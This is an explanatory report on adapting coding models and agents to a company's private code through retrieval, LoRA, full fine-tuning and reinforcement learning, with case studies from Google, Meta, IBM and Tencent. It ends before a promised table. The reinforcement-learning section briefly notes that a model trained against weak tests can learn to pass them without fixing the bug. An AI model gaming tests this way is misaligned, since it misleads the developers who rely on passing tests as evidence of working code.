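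With keyword search, the agent has to guess the right word. If a customer complains about slow refunds and the code calls them `reversals`, a search for "refund" may find nothing. Keyword search also treats code as plain text. *How Much Static Structure Do Code Agents Need?* (2026) points out that the agent therefore needs repeated searches to work out which functions call which. The results pile up in its context window, so some agents pass the searching to a sub-agent, which has its own context window and returns only a summary.

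### Searching an index

An index is a searchable copy of the code that a program prepares in advance. The program cuts the code into chunks, such as single functions, and a small model turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of perhaps a thousand numbers. Chunks with similar content get similar lists. When a question arrives, the model turns it into a list as well, and the program compares the question q with each chunk d:

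similarity = (q · d) ÷ (|q| × |d|).

The value is close to 1 when the two lists point in nearly the same direction. The most similar chunks go into the context window. When someone edits the code, the program only has to update the chunks that changed. An older method, BM25, needs no embeddings. It scores chunks by the words they share with the question and gives rare words more weight.

Indexes did well in two comparisons from 2026. *Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering* (Rafiei Oskooei, Ilci and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 720 questions about Python projects. Agents with an embedding index answered 65% correctly, compared with 46% for agents that delegated the search to a sub-agent. Much of that gap comes from Gemini 3 Flash, which did 50 points better with the index, while the other three models did 6 to 11 points better. About 42% of the sub-agent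 design's failures happened when the two agents passed information to each other, and these failures usually ended in a confident wrong answer. The index's lead shrank in larger projects, and the largest had only 861,000 lines, so the result may not hold for a big company's code.

In *Code Isn't Memory*, Bhola, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) tested agents using Claude Opus 4.7 on 91 tasks that involved changing code rather than answering questions. Their agent solved 50.4% of the tasks with an index that also recorded which functions call which, and 41.9% without it. A different agent that relied on keyword search solved 45.3%, and chance could explain the gap between that and 50.4%. The researchers work for SuperAGI, which makes the agent with the index. An index seems worth trying, but the gain over an agent that already searches well may be small.

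A model can still misuse the right documentation once it has it. In *To See is Not to Master*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models the exact documentation for every function they needed from two Python libraries that they hadn't seen in training. On one library, the success rate of Llama 3.1 70B rose only from 36% to 44%, and that of DeepSeek-V3 from 30% to 39%. In one failure, a smaller model passed in ordinary data where the documentation required at least one input to be in the library's own array format. Real retrieval, which found only 4% to 23% of the functions each task needed, did worse still.

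These models wrote their code in a single attempt. An agent would have run the code and received an error message about the wrong format. *Learning from Execution* (2026) describes a system that turns such results into written guidelines and retrieves them for later tasks, without training.

### Training a small addition to the weights

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, trains a small set of extra numbers and leaves the original weights alone. Most of a model's weights sit in large square or rectangular grids of numbers, called matrices. LoRA replaces a matrix W with

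W′ = W + (α/r) × B × A,

where B is tall and thin, A is short and wide, and α is a fixed number that sets the strength of the change. The rank r is the width of B and the height of A. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 16, B and A hold 2 × 4,096 × 16, or about 131,000, which is less than 1% as many.

Multiplying B by A gives a matrix the same size as W, so every number in W can change, but the change must be a combination of 16 patterns. This limits how much the model can learn. Kini and colleagues judged the limit too tight for Google's roughly one trillion tokens of training data, so they trained all the weights.

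LoRA is cheap enough for most firms to try. Standard free tools support it, and *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) notes that Thinking Machines Lab now sells it as a managed service for open-weight models. A firm can keep the small matrices, called an adapter, in a separate file and load them when needed. *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026), for example, describes how the developers of Mellum, a completion model with four billion weights, used LoRA to adapt it to their own internal code.

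Zhang and colleagues used LoRA to teach models the same two libraries. Little private-library code exists to train on, so each model wrote its own exercises and solutions from the documentation. Software threw out solutions that didn't run or that failed automatically generated tests. After training on 20,000 examples for one library, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B solved 48% of that library's tasks, up from 23%. After 6,000 examples for the other, Llama 3.1 8B solved 24%, up from 8%. In five of six combinations of model and library, training beat giving the untrained model perfect documentation. Combining training with perfect documentation did best in nearly every case, though poorly retrieved documentation sometimes made a trained model worse.

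Small models may also benefit from a separate adapter for each project. In *Code2LoRA*, Hotsko, Li and colleagues (2026) had a model with 1.5 billion weights fill in the expected results in the tests of 409 Python projects. It got 47% exactly right without help, 48% with retrieval, 50% with one adapter shared by all projects and 64% with one adapter per project. They also trained a second model that takes in a project's code and outputs an adapter for it. With these adapters, the first model got 64% right on projects left out of the second model's training, so a firm might one day avoid training an adapter for each repository. Nobody has shown that this works with large models, and adapters become outdated as the code changes.

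### Training all the weights

Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight in the model. When the training data is raw code instead of requests and answers, this is called continued pre-training. Full fine-tuning can add more knowledge than LoRA, but it needs more memory and puts more of the model's existing abilities at risk.

Wang and colleagues trained six small models on 120,000 of Tencent's C++ files. The slowest run, for a model with 6.7 billion weights, took 41 hours on eight graphics processors, which would cost about $660 at an assumed price of $2 per processor-hour. An engineer costs about $3,400 a week, based on DORA's figure of $176,000 a year, so preparing the data and testing the result are likely to cost far more than the computing.

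Training also lowered the models' average success rate on a standard set of short Python problems from 45% to 34%. This loss of earlier abilities is called catastrophic forgetting, and mixing general code into the training data can reduce it. Forgetting matters little if the model only completes C++, but a general assistant needs its other skills.

### Reinforcement learning on the firm's own work

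A firm could also use its past work for reinforcement learning. It would restore the code to its state before an old bug was fixed, have the model attempt the repair and reward attempts that pass the tests. Unlike fine-tuning on finished code, this rewards solutions that work even if no employee wrote them that way. This is hard to set up because each task needs a working copy of the software and tests that catch wrong answers. If the tests are weak, the model can learn to pass them without fixing the bug.

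Usage records are easier to collect, and a firm might use them to reward the model for completions that developers accept and keep. But developers readily accept short, obvious suggestions, so a reward for acceptance alone could teach the model to avoid longer and more useful ones.

Reinforcement learning can again require only modest computing. *Enhancing Repository-Level Code Completion with Reinforcement Learning in Real-World Scenarios* (2026) combines it with LoRA and reports a ten-hour training run on five processors. A firm can also train only the search component. In *CodeGrep* (2026), a search agent trained with reinforcement learning retrieved high-quality results in 43% of cases, compared with 7% for both BM25 and an embedding index. The researchers built the test set themselves from public code, so a firm can't assume the same advantage on its own code.

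### Fine-tuning against retrieval

Finkler and colleagues compared fine-tuning and retrieval using the same private data for both. One repository was the database program, with 13 million lines of C and C++, and the other was a Java system for managing buildings and equipment, with 1.3 million lines. Developers had told the researchers that they wanted to press one key and get a short, accurate completion within a couple of seconds, without typing a request.

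The training examples had to teach the model where to stop as well as what to write. A program looked for semantic scopes, stretches of code that form a meaningful unit, such as the arguments of a function call or the body of a loop. In these languages, matching brackets mark most of them. The program kept scopes of 50 to 1,000 bytes with at least 200 bytes of code before them. Each example paired the preceding code, up to about 3,000 bytes, with the scope and a marker for the end of the text. Some examples started partway through a scope, since a developer's cursor may be anywhere. Only errors in the scope counted in training, so the model wasn't trained to reproduce the code before it.

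This produced 200,000 examples from the database program and at least 260,000 from the Java system. The researchers used them to fine-tune two models with eight billion weights, Llama 3.1 and IBM's Granite. For retrieval, they put the same examples in an index, looked up the three or five whose preceding code was most similar, and added their completions to the input of a model that hadn't been fine-tuned. Developers helped write 329 test cases from files held out of training, and a search of the training data found none of the answers.

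The researchers scored each completion by its edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn it into the right answer, so lower is better. They measured this for the full output and for the output cut at the best possible point. The table gives Granite's results on the database program, with the distance at the best cut first and the full distance second.

| Code to complete | Untrained | With retrieval | Fine-tuned |
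|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments of a function call | 84 / 9,834 | 82 / 9,560 | 42 / 45 |
| Logging call | 347 / 9,783 | 170 / 10,188 | 129 / 144 |
| Body of a function | 404 / 8,631 | 338 / 9,359 | 321 / 1,266 |
| Body of an "if" statement | 188 / 10,174 | 194 / 10,897 | 229 / 239 |

Fine-tuning beat retrieval on the full output for every kind of code, in both repositories and with both models. The gap is very large because the models without fine-tuning kept writing long after they should have stopped. But an editor could cut the output at the closing bracket, which would remove much of retrieval's disadvantage. The distance at the best cut is a better measure of how well the models predicted the code itself, and those results are mixed. Fine-tuned Granite beat retrieval in eight of twelve comparisons across the two repositories. One of the eight was nearly a tie, and another may rest on a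 copying error, since the paper gives identical retrieval figures for two kinds of code. Fine-tuning helped most with logging and function calls, where a company's code tends to follow fixed patterns.

Developers who tried the fine-tuned Granite preferred it to the ordinary version. The fine-tuned model gave usable values for all the required arguments in the logging call that GPT-OSS-120B had got wrong, and it took about a second, compared with at least 30 seconds for GPT-OSS-120B.

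At Tencent, retrieval helped more than fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues gave each model 20 lines of code and asked for the next one. Averaged over the six models, the share of exact matches was 25% without help, 44% with fine-tuning, 54% with BM25 retrieval and 57% with both. Increasing the amount of code from 90,000 to 120,000 files also helped retrieval more than fine-tuning. However, adding five retrieved passages made the input about ten times longer and cut the models' text-processing speed by 78%.

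Differences in method may explain much of the disagreement. IBM's retrieval may have been weak because its researchers used a small general-purpose model to make their embeddings. At Tencent, the result ranged from 24%, no better than adding random passages, to 54%, depending on the search method. However, Tencent's fine-tuning used raw blocks of code that didn't teach the models where to stop. IBM also checked that the answers weren't elsewhere in the data. Tencent kept its test files separate but doesn't report that check, which matters because retrieval does especially well when another file contains a nearly identical line. Neither study shows that retrieval or fine-tuning is better in general, and the Tencent result suggests that a firm with the means should combine them.

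### Does the result carry over to agents?

A model completing code has about a second and no chance to look anything up, so knowledge stored in its weights is especially valuable. An agent has minutes, so it could search for the logging function, read its definition and a dozen existing calls, and run the code to check the result. The fine-tuned models in these comparisons also had at most eight billion weights, while the best agents use much larger models whose weights are private. A firm that chooses a small model it can train may lose more in general ability than it gains in knowledge of its own code.

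Training could still help agents, because an agent searches only for what it has reason to look for. In the security tests by Yu and colleagues, agents that could explore a whole project found the relevant safeguard in only about a third of runs. A model trained on the firm's code might add the safeguard from memory or at least search for it. It might also need fewer searches, and so use fewer tokens on every task.

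There is little direct evidence either way. Finkler and colleagues leave agents to future work. Khatri found that agents failed through lack of skill, but on public projects, which models may have seen in training. Google has come closest to a large test by comparing a Gemini model trained on Google's code with the ordinary one, but few firms could train a model of that size.

### When to train and when context is enough

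Training makes most sense for completion, where developers need answers within about a second and a small, fast model handles a large number of requests. It also suits firms that must run a small model on their own machines, or that use a programming language or library with few public examples. The code should follow consistent patterns, because a model learns little from fine-tuning if every team writes its logging calls differently. The firm also needs staff to retrain and test the model as the code changes.

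For a firm that uses a leading commercial model as an agent, context is the better starting point. A short instruction file and keyword search take very little work to set up, and an index is a reasonable next step if agents often fail to find the right files. Unlike weights, context also stays up to date with the code.

A firm can choose between these options by testing them on its own recent changes. For each change, it can restore the code to its earlier state, run the agent with and without the index or the trained model, and count how often the tests pass. Khatri estimates that reliably detecting a difference of ten percentage points takes 120 to 200 tasks, and repeating the same few tasks many times is a poor substitute for adding more tasks.

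## What happened when Google trained a model on its own code?

Google trained an adapted version of Gemini, called Gemini for Google, on about a trillion tokens of its own engineering data. Kini and colleagues, who described the model in May 2026, also compared it with the ordinary Gemini in a randomised experiment on 29,000 people. This is the most fully documented case of a large company training a model on its own code.

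### Turning engineering work into training data

A trillion tokens is about 50 times as many as two billion lines of code would contain, so most of the data records how the code changed and how engineers worked, although the same code may also appear in several formats. The table lists the six categories of data. Their shares come from a sample mixture that Kini and colleagues give only as an illustration.

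| Category | Contents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Code generation | Developers' code in several formats, including fill-in-the-middle | 25% |
| Activity timelines | Tools, searches and documents that engineers used during a task | 23% |
| Issues and fixes | Build errors, failed tests and bugs, with their repairs | 22% |
| Change generation | Submitted changes, with their descriptions and review comments | 20% |
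| Knowledge | Documentation, design documents, questions and answers | 5% |
| Logs and performance | Records from live systems, and edits that made programs faster | 5% |

Code reviews supply ready-made examples, because a reviewer writes down what is wrong and the author then corrects it. Suppose a reviewer comments that a function crashes when the list is empty, and the author adds two lines:

```diff
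 def average_price(items):
+    if not items:
+        return 0
     return sum(items) / len(items)
```

The original function and the comment become the input, and the edit becomes the text the model has to predict. Training raises the probability

P(edit | original code, comment).

As in IBM's fine-tuning, only errors in the part to be predicted count, which here means the changed tokens.

Failed builds provide training examples in the same way, with the error message in place of the comment. Google's editor logs a developer's work as a series of snapshots. If the build fails at snapshot 2 and succeeds at snapshot 5, the difference between the two is probably the repair. This gave Google millions of examples without hand labelling, though some probably include unrelated changes the developer made before the build succeeded.

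More data didn't always help. For some past changes, Google generated a plausible sequence of searches, opened files and reasoning steps leading to the final edit. Kini and colleagues had hoped this would improve the model's reasoning, but it made the model worse at calling tools after post-training. They think the wordy examples interfered with the exact syntax that tool calls need. Early custom data formats also caused problems, so they switched to formats Gemini had already seen in pre-training.

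### Why the model forgot, and what helped

At first, Google continued training Gemini from the end of its pre-training. The resulting model was good at changing Google's existing code but much worse at other work, a case of catastrophic forgetting. The table shows the percentage of problems each version solved on the first attempt.

| Version | Data science | Code from a description | Competitive programming |
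|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Gemini | 45.8 | 74.6 | 16.6 |
| Trained on from the end of pre-training | 11.9 | 36.3 | 1.3 |
| Trained on from an earlier point, with replay | 39.0 | 70.3 | 12.0 |

Forgetting happens because all of a model's abilities share the same weights. Each training step moves the weights in the direction that reduces the error on the current data. If nearly all of that data is Google's, a step can make the model worse at competition problems without noticeably raising the measured error, and the damage builds up over many steps.

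Replay mixes some of the original pre-training data in with Google's data. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a training step would lower the error on Google's data by 2 units and raise the error on general data by 6. Training on Google's data alone would take that step. If 30% of the mixture is general data, the combined error changes by 0.7 × (−2) + 0.3 × 6 = +0.4, so training avoids the step. At 20%, the change is −0.4 and training takes it. Kini and colleagues don't give the share they used.

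Google's researchers also started from an earlier checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights from before the last phase of pre-training. They don't explain in detail why this works. A likely reason is that pre-training usually ends with ever smaller adjustments, which settle the weights into a state that suits the general data, and training on new data then disturbs that state. A model trained on Google's data earlier can settle into a state that suits both the general data and Google's.

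Together, the two measures recovered 70% to 89% of the lost points. Kini and colleagues report only the combined effect, so the contribution of each is unknown. The competitive programming score is still 28% below the original.

Another problem came from Gemini's structure. Parts of the network consist of many parallel sub-networks called experts, and a component called the router sends each token to only a few of them. Each expert can process only a limited number of tokens at a time, so the router has to spread them out. Google's data is much more uniform than the public web, and the router sent too much of it to the same experts.

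For example, eight experts that can each take 125 tokens have room for 800. If the router sends 400 of those to one expert, it has to drop 275, or 34% of the total, and the model learns less from the dropped tokens. In Google's training, scores stopped improving about 45% of the way through the run. Kini and colleagues changed the routing method to prevent this, but they don't describe the change.

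In post-training, Google then combined Gemini's usual examples with its own internal ones, such as logged requests to change code and questions to an internal chatbot. It made a fast version for code completion, built on Gemini Flash, and a stronger one for complex work, built on Gemini Pro.

### The experiment with 29,000 developers

In September 2025, Google randomly gave its developers either the trained model or the ordinary one, without telling them which. The analysis covers seven working days. Developers mainly used the model as an agent in their editor, and 97% of usage was of the stronger version, built on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

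With the trained model, the agent needed 23% fewer iterations per turn, and the average turn took 9% less time. Iterations therefore took about 18% longer on average (0.91 ÷ 0.77), so the time saved was smaller than the drop in iterations suggests. Kini and colleagues interpret that drop as a sign that developers had to go back and forth less to get what they wanted.

Developers accepted 4.5% more of the trained model's code than of the ordinary model's, and the share of accepted code still present in the submitted change was 16.8% higher. These are relative changes, and Google doesn't publish the underlying rates. Together they mean that the share of proposed lines that end up in a submitted change rises by about 22%, whatever the starting rates. For example, if 30 of every 100 lines proposed by the ordinary model ended up in a submitted change, nearly 37 of the trained model's would.

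The number of submitted changes that used the agent rose by between 11% and 14%. Total output may have risen less, because developers may have given the agent some changes they would otherwise have made by hand. The experiment didn't measure how long whole tasks took or how many bugs the code contained.

The comparison was less blind than Google intended. Many developers had evidently used the trained model before, because those given the ordinary one complained that quality had dropped, and some looked for ways around the experiment. Their habits and instructions may have suited the trained model, and annoyance may have made them reject more code. Both would exaggerate the benefit of training. Anyone who regained access to the trained model would have made the measured difference smaller. But developers also complained specifically that the ordinary model took many more turns to get Google's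 build rules and imports right, which is the kind of knowledge that training should supply.

The gains on standard tests were modest. The trained model did 5% better than the ordinary one on SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked version of the bug-fixing test, and 4% to 5% better on two of Google's internal tests. It did 16% worse on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many subjects, 6% worse on a test of olympiad mathematics and 4% worse on questions that combine text and images. Kini and colleagues describe the model's general reasoning as preserved, which fits most of the results but not the 16% fall on Humanity's Last Exam.

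### What the migrations add

A migration is a large, repetitive change across a codebase. Google Ads, for example, stored many identification numbers (IDs) in 32 bits, which allows a maximum of 2,147,483,647, and expected to run out. Converting the IDs to 64 bits means changing all the code that stores or handles them. Some of that code is easy to miss, such as a function that reads the first bit of a number by shifting it 31 places, which must now shift it 63.

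Ziftci, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Migrating Code At Scale With LLMs At Google*, explain how they divided this work between ordinary software and a model:

1. An index of Google's code lists every reference to the number, then the references to those references, up to five steps away.
2. Fixed rules sort out the places that clearly need no change.
3. The model receives each remaining file, with the suspect lines marked and a short instruction, and makes three attempts.
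4. Software discards any attempt that changes only the spacing, doesn't build or breaks a test. If no attempt passes, a developer makes the change.
5. Developers check the result and send it to the owners of the code for review.

Over twelve months, three developers carried out 39 such migrations. The model generated 74% of the 595 submitted changes, and the developers estimated that the work took half as long as it would have by hand.

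Google used the same approach on other old code. *How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?* (Nikolov, Codecasa and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google moved 5,359 test files to a newer version of JUnit, a testing library, in three months. About 87% of the generated code was committed unchanged. Reviewers couldn't keep up, so the team limited how many changes it generated each week. Technical leads estimated a saving of 89% on small groups of files when replacing an outdated library for dates and times.

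Kini and colleagues count the number and JUnit migrations among the successes of Gemini for Google. However, the teams used earlier versions of Gemini trained on Google's code, and the time savings are the engineers' own estimates. Nikolov and colleagues did not compare their approach with others, so it's unclear how much the training contributed. The migrations also relied heavily on the index and the tests. In the date and time migration, Gemini could already work with both public libraries, and the team put Google's internal conversion functions in the prompt.

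Kini and colleagues also credit the model with saving computing power. A system called ECO uses it to find and rewrite inefficient code, and has made more than 6,400 changes to live software. Google estimates that these changes save the equivalent of 500,000 processor cores every quarter.

### Would good context have worked as well?

The 2025 experiment compared two models inside the same agent, so it is evidence that training can help agents as well as completion tools. It doesn't show whether better retrieval or written instructions would have helped the ordinary model just as much, a comparison Kini and colleagues left out "for brevity's sake". They reasonably object that retrieval has mixed results and depends on how well it finds the right material, but that doesn't establish that it would have helped less than training here.

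In a later Google project, described in *A Multi-agent AI System for Deep Learning Model Migration*, Nikolov, Kumar and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 3 Pro to move YouTube's machine-learning models from TensorFlow, an older Google framework, to its successor JAX. They guided it with playbooks, which are text files of rules and examples, and mention no training on Google's code. An engineer supervised Gemini as it drafted the YouTube playbook from two models that people had already migrated.

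The researchers tested four set-ups more than ten times on each of six models. Another copy of Gemini scored each result against a checklist of the parts it should contain. A single agent scored 40% on average without the migration playbooks and 36% with them. When one agent planned the work and another handed it out in small pieces, the score was 59% without the YouTube playbook and 78% with it. The single agent often stopped after writing a skeleton, and the researchers think the playbooks' 3,000 or so lines overwhelmed it.

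Experts still had to review and repair the generated code, which took about two and five hours for two models, compared with 16 and 32 hours to migrate them by hand. The checklist measures completeness, so a high score doesn't guarantee correct code. Many of the migrated models had not yet gone into use.

This project shows that a newer model without special training can do demanding work on Google's code if someone organises the task and supplies the right instructions, but it didn't test a trained model against an untrained one either. Gemini 3 was already available when Kini and colleagues published their results for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The advantage of training may be smaller with a stronger base model, or it may persist because public data doesn't cover Google's internal libraries.

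### Meta and other companies

Meta has trained models on its own code since at least 2023. *AI-assisted Code Authoring at Scale* (2023) describes CodeCompose, a completion tool that Meta gave to 16,000 developers. The tool wrote 8% of its users' code, and training on internal code improved its offline scores by factors of 1.4 and 4.1. By the time of *Multi-line AI-assisted Code Authoring* (2024), Meta had switched to a fine-tuned version of CodeLlama, an open-weight model with seven billion parameters.

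Meta used review comments in much the same way as Google. In *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale*, Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues (2025) started with a 70-billion-weight version of Llama, Meta's open-weight model. They trained it first on Meta's code, then on 64,000 review comments, each paired with the edit that resolved it. Paid annotators took 14 weeks to bring the number of pairs to 18,000. A small model trained on some of their labels then picked out another 46,000 in less than a day.

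On 206 test comments, the trained model produced exactly the edit that the code's author had made 68% of the time, compared with 59% for OpenAI's GPT-4o, a difference of about 19 comments. Counting exact matches also favours a model trained on Meta's style, and GPT-4o tended to use outdated functions that Meta's engineers avoid. Both models received only the file, the comment and the relevant lines, so this comparison also lacked retrieval. In everyday use, developers applied the trained model's edit for 19.7% of the comments that called for one. For GPT-4o, the paper's figures imply a rate of either about 10.5% or about 13%.

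Before the full launch, Meta ran a randomised trial in which reviews took over 5% longer because reviewers also checked the suggested edits. When Meta showed the suggestions only to the author of the change, the delay disappeared.

Meta is still collecting such data. The Information reports that in 2026 Meta asked engineers to write at least one change a week with its in-house agent, MetaCode, and to submit corrections when the model got something wrong. Meta plans to use them in post-training its next model.

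A company that builds its own model may have to accept weaker general ability. *Software Engineering LLMs* (Ebrahimi, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding model with 92 billion weights that serves more than 100,000 developers at a large technology company. The paper doesn't name the company, but one of the researchers works at Huawei. Training on 4,572 worked examples of refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does) raised the model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 62% to 67%. The best commercial and open-weight models score above 96%. The test uses public projects, so the gap may be smaller on the company's own code.

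Infosys built Mify-Coder, described in *State-of-the-Art Small Language Coder Model* (2025), from public and synthetic data rather than private code. With 2.5 billion weights, it can run on an ordinary desktop computer.

### Can other firms copy Google?

Kini and colleagues present their method as one that other organisations can repeat. The data is the easiest part to copy, because many firms keep years of reviews, build errors and repairs. The training is harder to copy, because Google owned Gemini's earlier checkpoints and original pre-training data and used both to keep the model from forgetting what it had already learned. A firm that downloads an open-weight model usually gets only the finished weights, so it has to replay general data of its own instead.

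The cost also goes well beyond computing. Lorica (2026), in *What I learned from companies training their own models*, describes how Thomson Reuters trained an open-weight model on legal and regulatory text. The final run cost less than $450,000 in computing, but the company's technology chief put the whole two-year effort, including some 30 scientists and engineers, at about $40 million. The company had first tried LoRA, which improved the model on the target tasks but made it worse at others.

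C3 AI, which sells AI software to businesses, has a proprietary system that doesn't appear in public data. Before training a model on it, the company tried GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on 97 of its own programming tasks. According to Lorica, the pass rate was 11% with retrieval alone. Agents with access to C3 AI's tools reached about 60% but took about two minutes per request. The company, which has a commercial interest in promoting its own models, cites these results as its reason for fine-tuning them.

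Cloud companies now sell part of what Google had in-house. Amazon's Nova Forge supplies checkpoints of Amazon's models and runs the training, and Reddit has used it to build a model for moderating posts. It cost $100,000 a year in December 2025, according to a CNBC report that Lorica cites. That price doesn't include the staff who select the data and test the resulting model.

A specialised model can be useful even if it does only part of a firm's work. Thomson Reuters' own model handles 5% to 10% of requests in the company's legal assistant, mainly those that involve analysing large sets of documents, while commercial and smaller models handle the rest.

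## Why is it hard to keep such a model up to date?

A model's weights stay the same when developers change the code, so the model falls further behind every week. Kini and colleagues describe one round of training on Google's code and give no schedule for repeating it.

Suppose that 1% of a codebase's lines, chosen at random, change each week. After 26 weeks, 23% of the lines the model learned from are out of date (1 − 0.99²⁶), and after a year 41% are. In practice, fewer different lines change, because developers edit some files constantly and others almost never. But developers also want most of their suggestions in the files they edit most, so more than 23% of the code on their screens could be out of date after 26 weeks.

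Retiring an interface can make a model's suggestions outdated, while many other edits, such as rewording a comment, do no harm. Suppose a firm replaces its logging function, `log_event(text, 0, 0, 3)`, with `record(text, level="error")`. If the training data contained 10,000 calls to the old function and none to the new one, the model will keep suggesting `log_event`. If the firm has deleted `log_event`, the build fails and the developer sees the mistake at once. But firms often keep an old function working while they replace its calls. The suggested code then runs normally and adds one more call for someone to replace.

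### One update, step by step

A firm that retrains its model every few months uses a copy of the codebase from a single date, say 1 June. That copy may include an unfinished migration, with 9,000 calls to the old function, `log_event`, and 1,000 to its replacement, `record`. After training, the model will mix the two, sometimes in the same file. If the firm keeps a list of retired functions, it can use software to remove or label the old calls before training.

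Software then removes duplicates, secrets and dead code. If forty teams have copied the same file, the model learns from it forty times and repeats its quirks elsewhere. The model can suggest a password left in the code to another team, and the firm can't easily remove it from the weights. Dead code, which nothing runs any more, is full of retired interfaces that the model could learn. But the software can also remove code that is still in use, because some functions look dead when other programs call them only by a name stored in a settings file. The model then does badly on that code.

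The firm also has to give recent changes more weight. Based on frequency alone, the model would suggest the old function, `log_event`, about 90% of the time. If each call to `record` counts 36 times, the new function makes up 80% of the weighted total (36,000 of 45,000). If the weight is too high, the model learns too much from the firm's recent work. A sign of this is that developers accept fewer suggestions in the parts of the codebase that rarely change.

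The firm replays general data during training to limit catastrophic forgetting, as Google did. *A Survey of Vibe Coding with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that DeepSeek replayed 30% of its original pre-training data. Qwen2.5-Coder did over 20% better on average when trained on a mixture of 70% code, 20% text and 10% mathematics than on code alone. The survey also describes a "stability gap", in which performance drops sharply at the start of training on new data and recovers later. A firm that stops training early to save money may release the model at its worst point, so it needs to run general tests throughout.

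The firm should test the model on changes that developers made after 1 June, since the earlier ones are in its training data. Google measured its model throughout training on tasks such as repairing builds and predicting completions that developers had accepted. Even with a cutoff date, answers can leak into the training data. If the snapshot includes unfinished branches, it may contain a fix that reached the main code only in July, and a review comment from May may quote the fix in full. The model then scores well in testing but works less well for the developers who use it.

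With public code, the base model's training data may also include the answers, and outsiders can seldom check. One test is to compare results on work from before and after a model's knowledge cutoff, the date when its training data ends. *DoGBench* (2026) did this for four agents on 205 documentation tasks. All four scored lower on the later work, by 0.3 to 3.7 points, but chance could explain each gap. This is mildly reassuring about documentation but is little evidence about code.

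If the new model passes, the firm gives it to a randomly chosen group of staff and compares their results with everyone else's. The average can hide worse suggestions for a team that works in a rare language, so the firm should also check each large team separately. A week is long enough to measure which suggestions developers accept, but not to find bugs that appear months later.

Finally, the firm keeps the old weights, along with their settings and instructions, so that it can switch back. But the old model becomes more outdated over time. If two quarterly updates in a row fail, it is more than six months old, and after switching back, developers may again get suggestions that use retired interfaces.

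### Old and new versions in the same weights

Retraining a model on a library's new interface doesn't delete what it learned about the old one, so it can confuse the two. *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models for this confusion on 29 versions of three public Python libraries, PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy. The roughly 125,000 tasks included filling in a missing call and listing a function's inputs from memory. GPT-5.4 averaged 92.0 on functions that had stayed the same in every version and 86.4 on those that had changed. The largest Qwen3.5 model scored 80.2 and 68.9.

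On functions that had changed, models scored lower on newer versions of the libraries. Larger Qwen3.5 models did better overall, but their scores fell just as steeply. More reasoning time also raised scores but did not close the gap. When models listed a function's inputs, typically 6% to 14% of those inputs belonged to a different version.

Telling the model which version to use didn't help. Adding a description of the function, with its name removed, raised accuracy by 10 to 20 points. That gain probably overstates how much documentation helps with changed functions, because the description also identifies the function the developer wants, which would help even if the function had never changed.

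The models had no tools, whereas an agent could have read the installed library. Cipollone and colleagues argue that agents remain exposed because they look things up only when something prompts them to, and an old function that still runs gives them no reason to. In *Environment-Aware Code Generation* (2026), the strongest method succeeded on migration tasks 80% of the time if outdated functions that still worked counted as correct, and 50% if they didn't.

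### Forgetting over many rounds

Small losses in each round of training can add up. If every monthly update made a model forget 3% of what it still knew about the unchanged code, it would have lost 31% after a year (1 − 0.97¹²). A firm can avoid this by going back to the original weights each time and training on all the changes since, but that training set grows with every round. If training on one month's changes takes one unit of computing, ten monthly updates take 10 units when each adds only the latest changes, and 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 units when each starts again from the original weights.

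*Temporal Adaptive Fine-Tuning for Code Comprehension* (Wolf, Rani and Gall, October 2026) presents a method for this problem. It divides the history of 12 Python projects into ten periods and uses a language model to write three kinds of question about each code change: questions whose answer changed, questions about the same file whose answer didn't, and questions close to the changed part whose answer didn't change either. For example, if a function gains a required input, the answer to "how do I call it?" changes, but the answer to a question about its helper function doesn't. The full set has 255,295 questions.

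In each period, the method continues training from the previous period's weights and minimises

L = λ₁ × L_preference + λ₂ × L_new + λ₃ × L_retained.

The preference term falls as the model favours the new answer more strongly over the outdated one. The second term falls as the model gives the new answer a higher probability, and the third falls as it gives a higher probability to answers that are still correct. The λs set the balance between the three terms. Ordinary fine-tuning has only the second term, so it doesn't mark the old answer as wrong.

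The table shows the percentage of questions that GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model, answered correctly, averaged over the ten periods.

| Training method | Changed answers | Unchanged answers, same file | Unchanged answers, near the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning, once at the end | 72.0 | 29.3 | 31.2 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, from the start in each period | 67.5 | 30.1 | 31.4 |
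| New method without the retained answers | 95.4 | 27.7 | 29.4 |
| Full new method | 85.0 | 63.3 | 46.1 |

Without the retained answers, the model learned the changes almost perfectly but got nearly three-quarters of the unchanged facts wrong. The full method scored ten points lower on the changes but more than doubled the score on unchanged facts in the same file. Its score on those facts was 64% in the first period and 67% in the last, so forgetting didn't build up over these ten rounds.

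The comparison is skewed towards the new method, however, because the ordinary fine-tuning used only changed answers during the updates. Some of the new method's advantage therefore comes from replay, which a careful firm would use anyway. The last column is the hardest test because its questions played no part in the updates, and even the best result there is under half. Wolf and colleagues tested answering questions about code, not writing it, and compared their method with other ways of changing the weights but not with retrieval.

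All ten updates together took only 2.8 hours of computing, compared with 1.1 hours for one round of ordinary fine-tuning and 7.0 hours for starting again in each period. As with Tencent's models, the staff time for each update would probably cost far more than the computing.

### Code that the model wrote itself

AI now drafts over 75% of Google's new code, so a fresh snapshot contains a lot of code that the assistant wrote, and giving recent changes more weight raises that share. If the model suggests `log_event` and developers accept it, the next snapshot contains more calls to `log_event`, and the next model is more likely to suggest it. Kini and colleagues do not cover training on agents' records.

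*When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (Song, Cai and Zhao, 2026) tested an extreme version of this loop on four small models with 1.1 to 7 billion weights. In each of five rounds, a model wrote programs, a filter selected 5,000 of them, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on those. They compared filters with fixed rules, such as whether the code compiles, filters that used the model's own scores, and no filter. The table gives the percentage of correct solutions on HumanEval+, a set of short programming problems.

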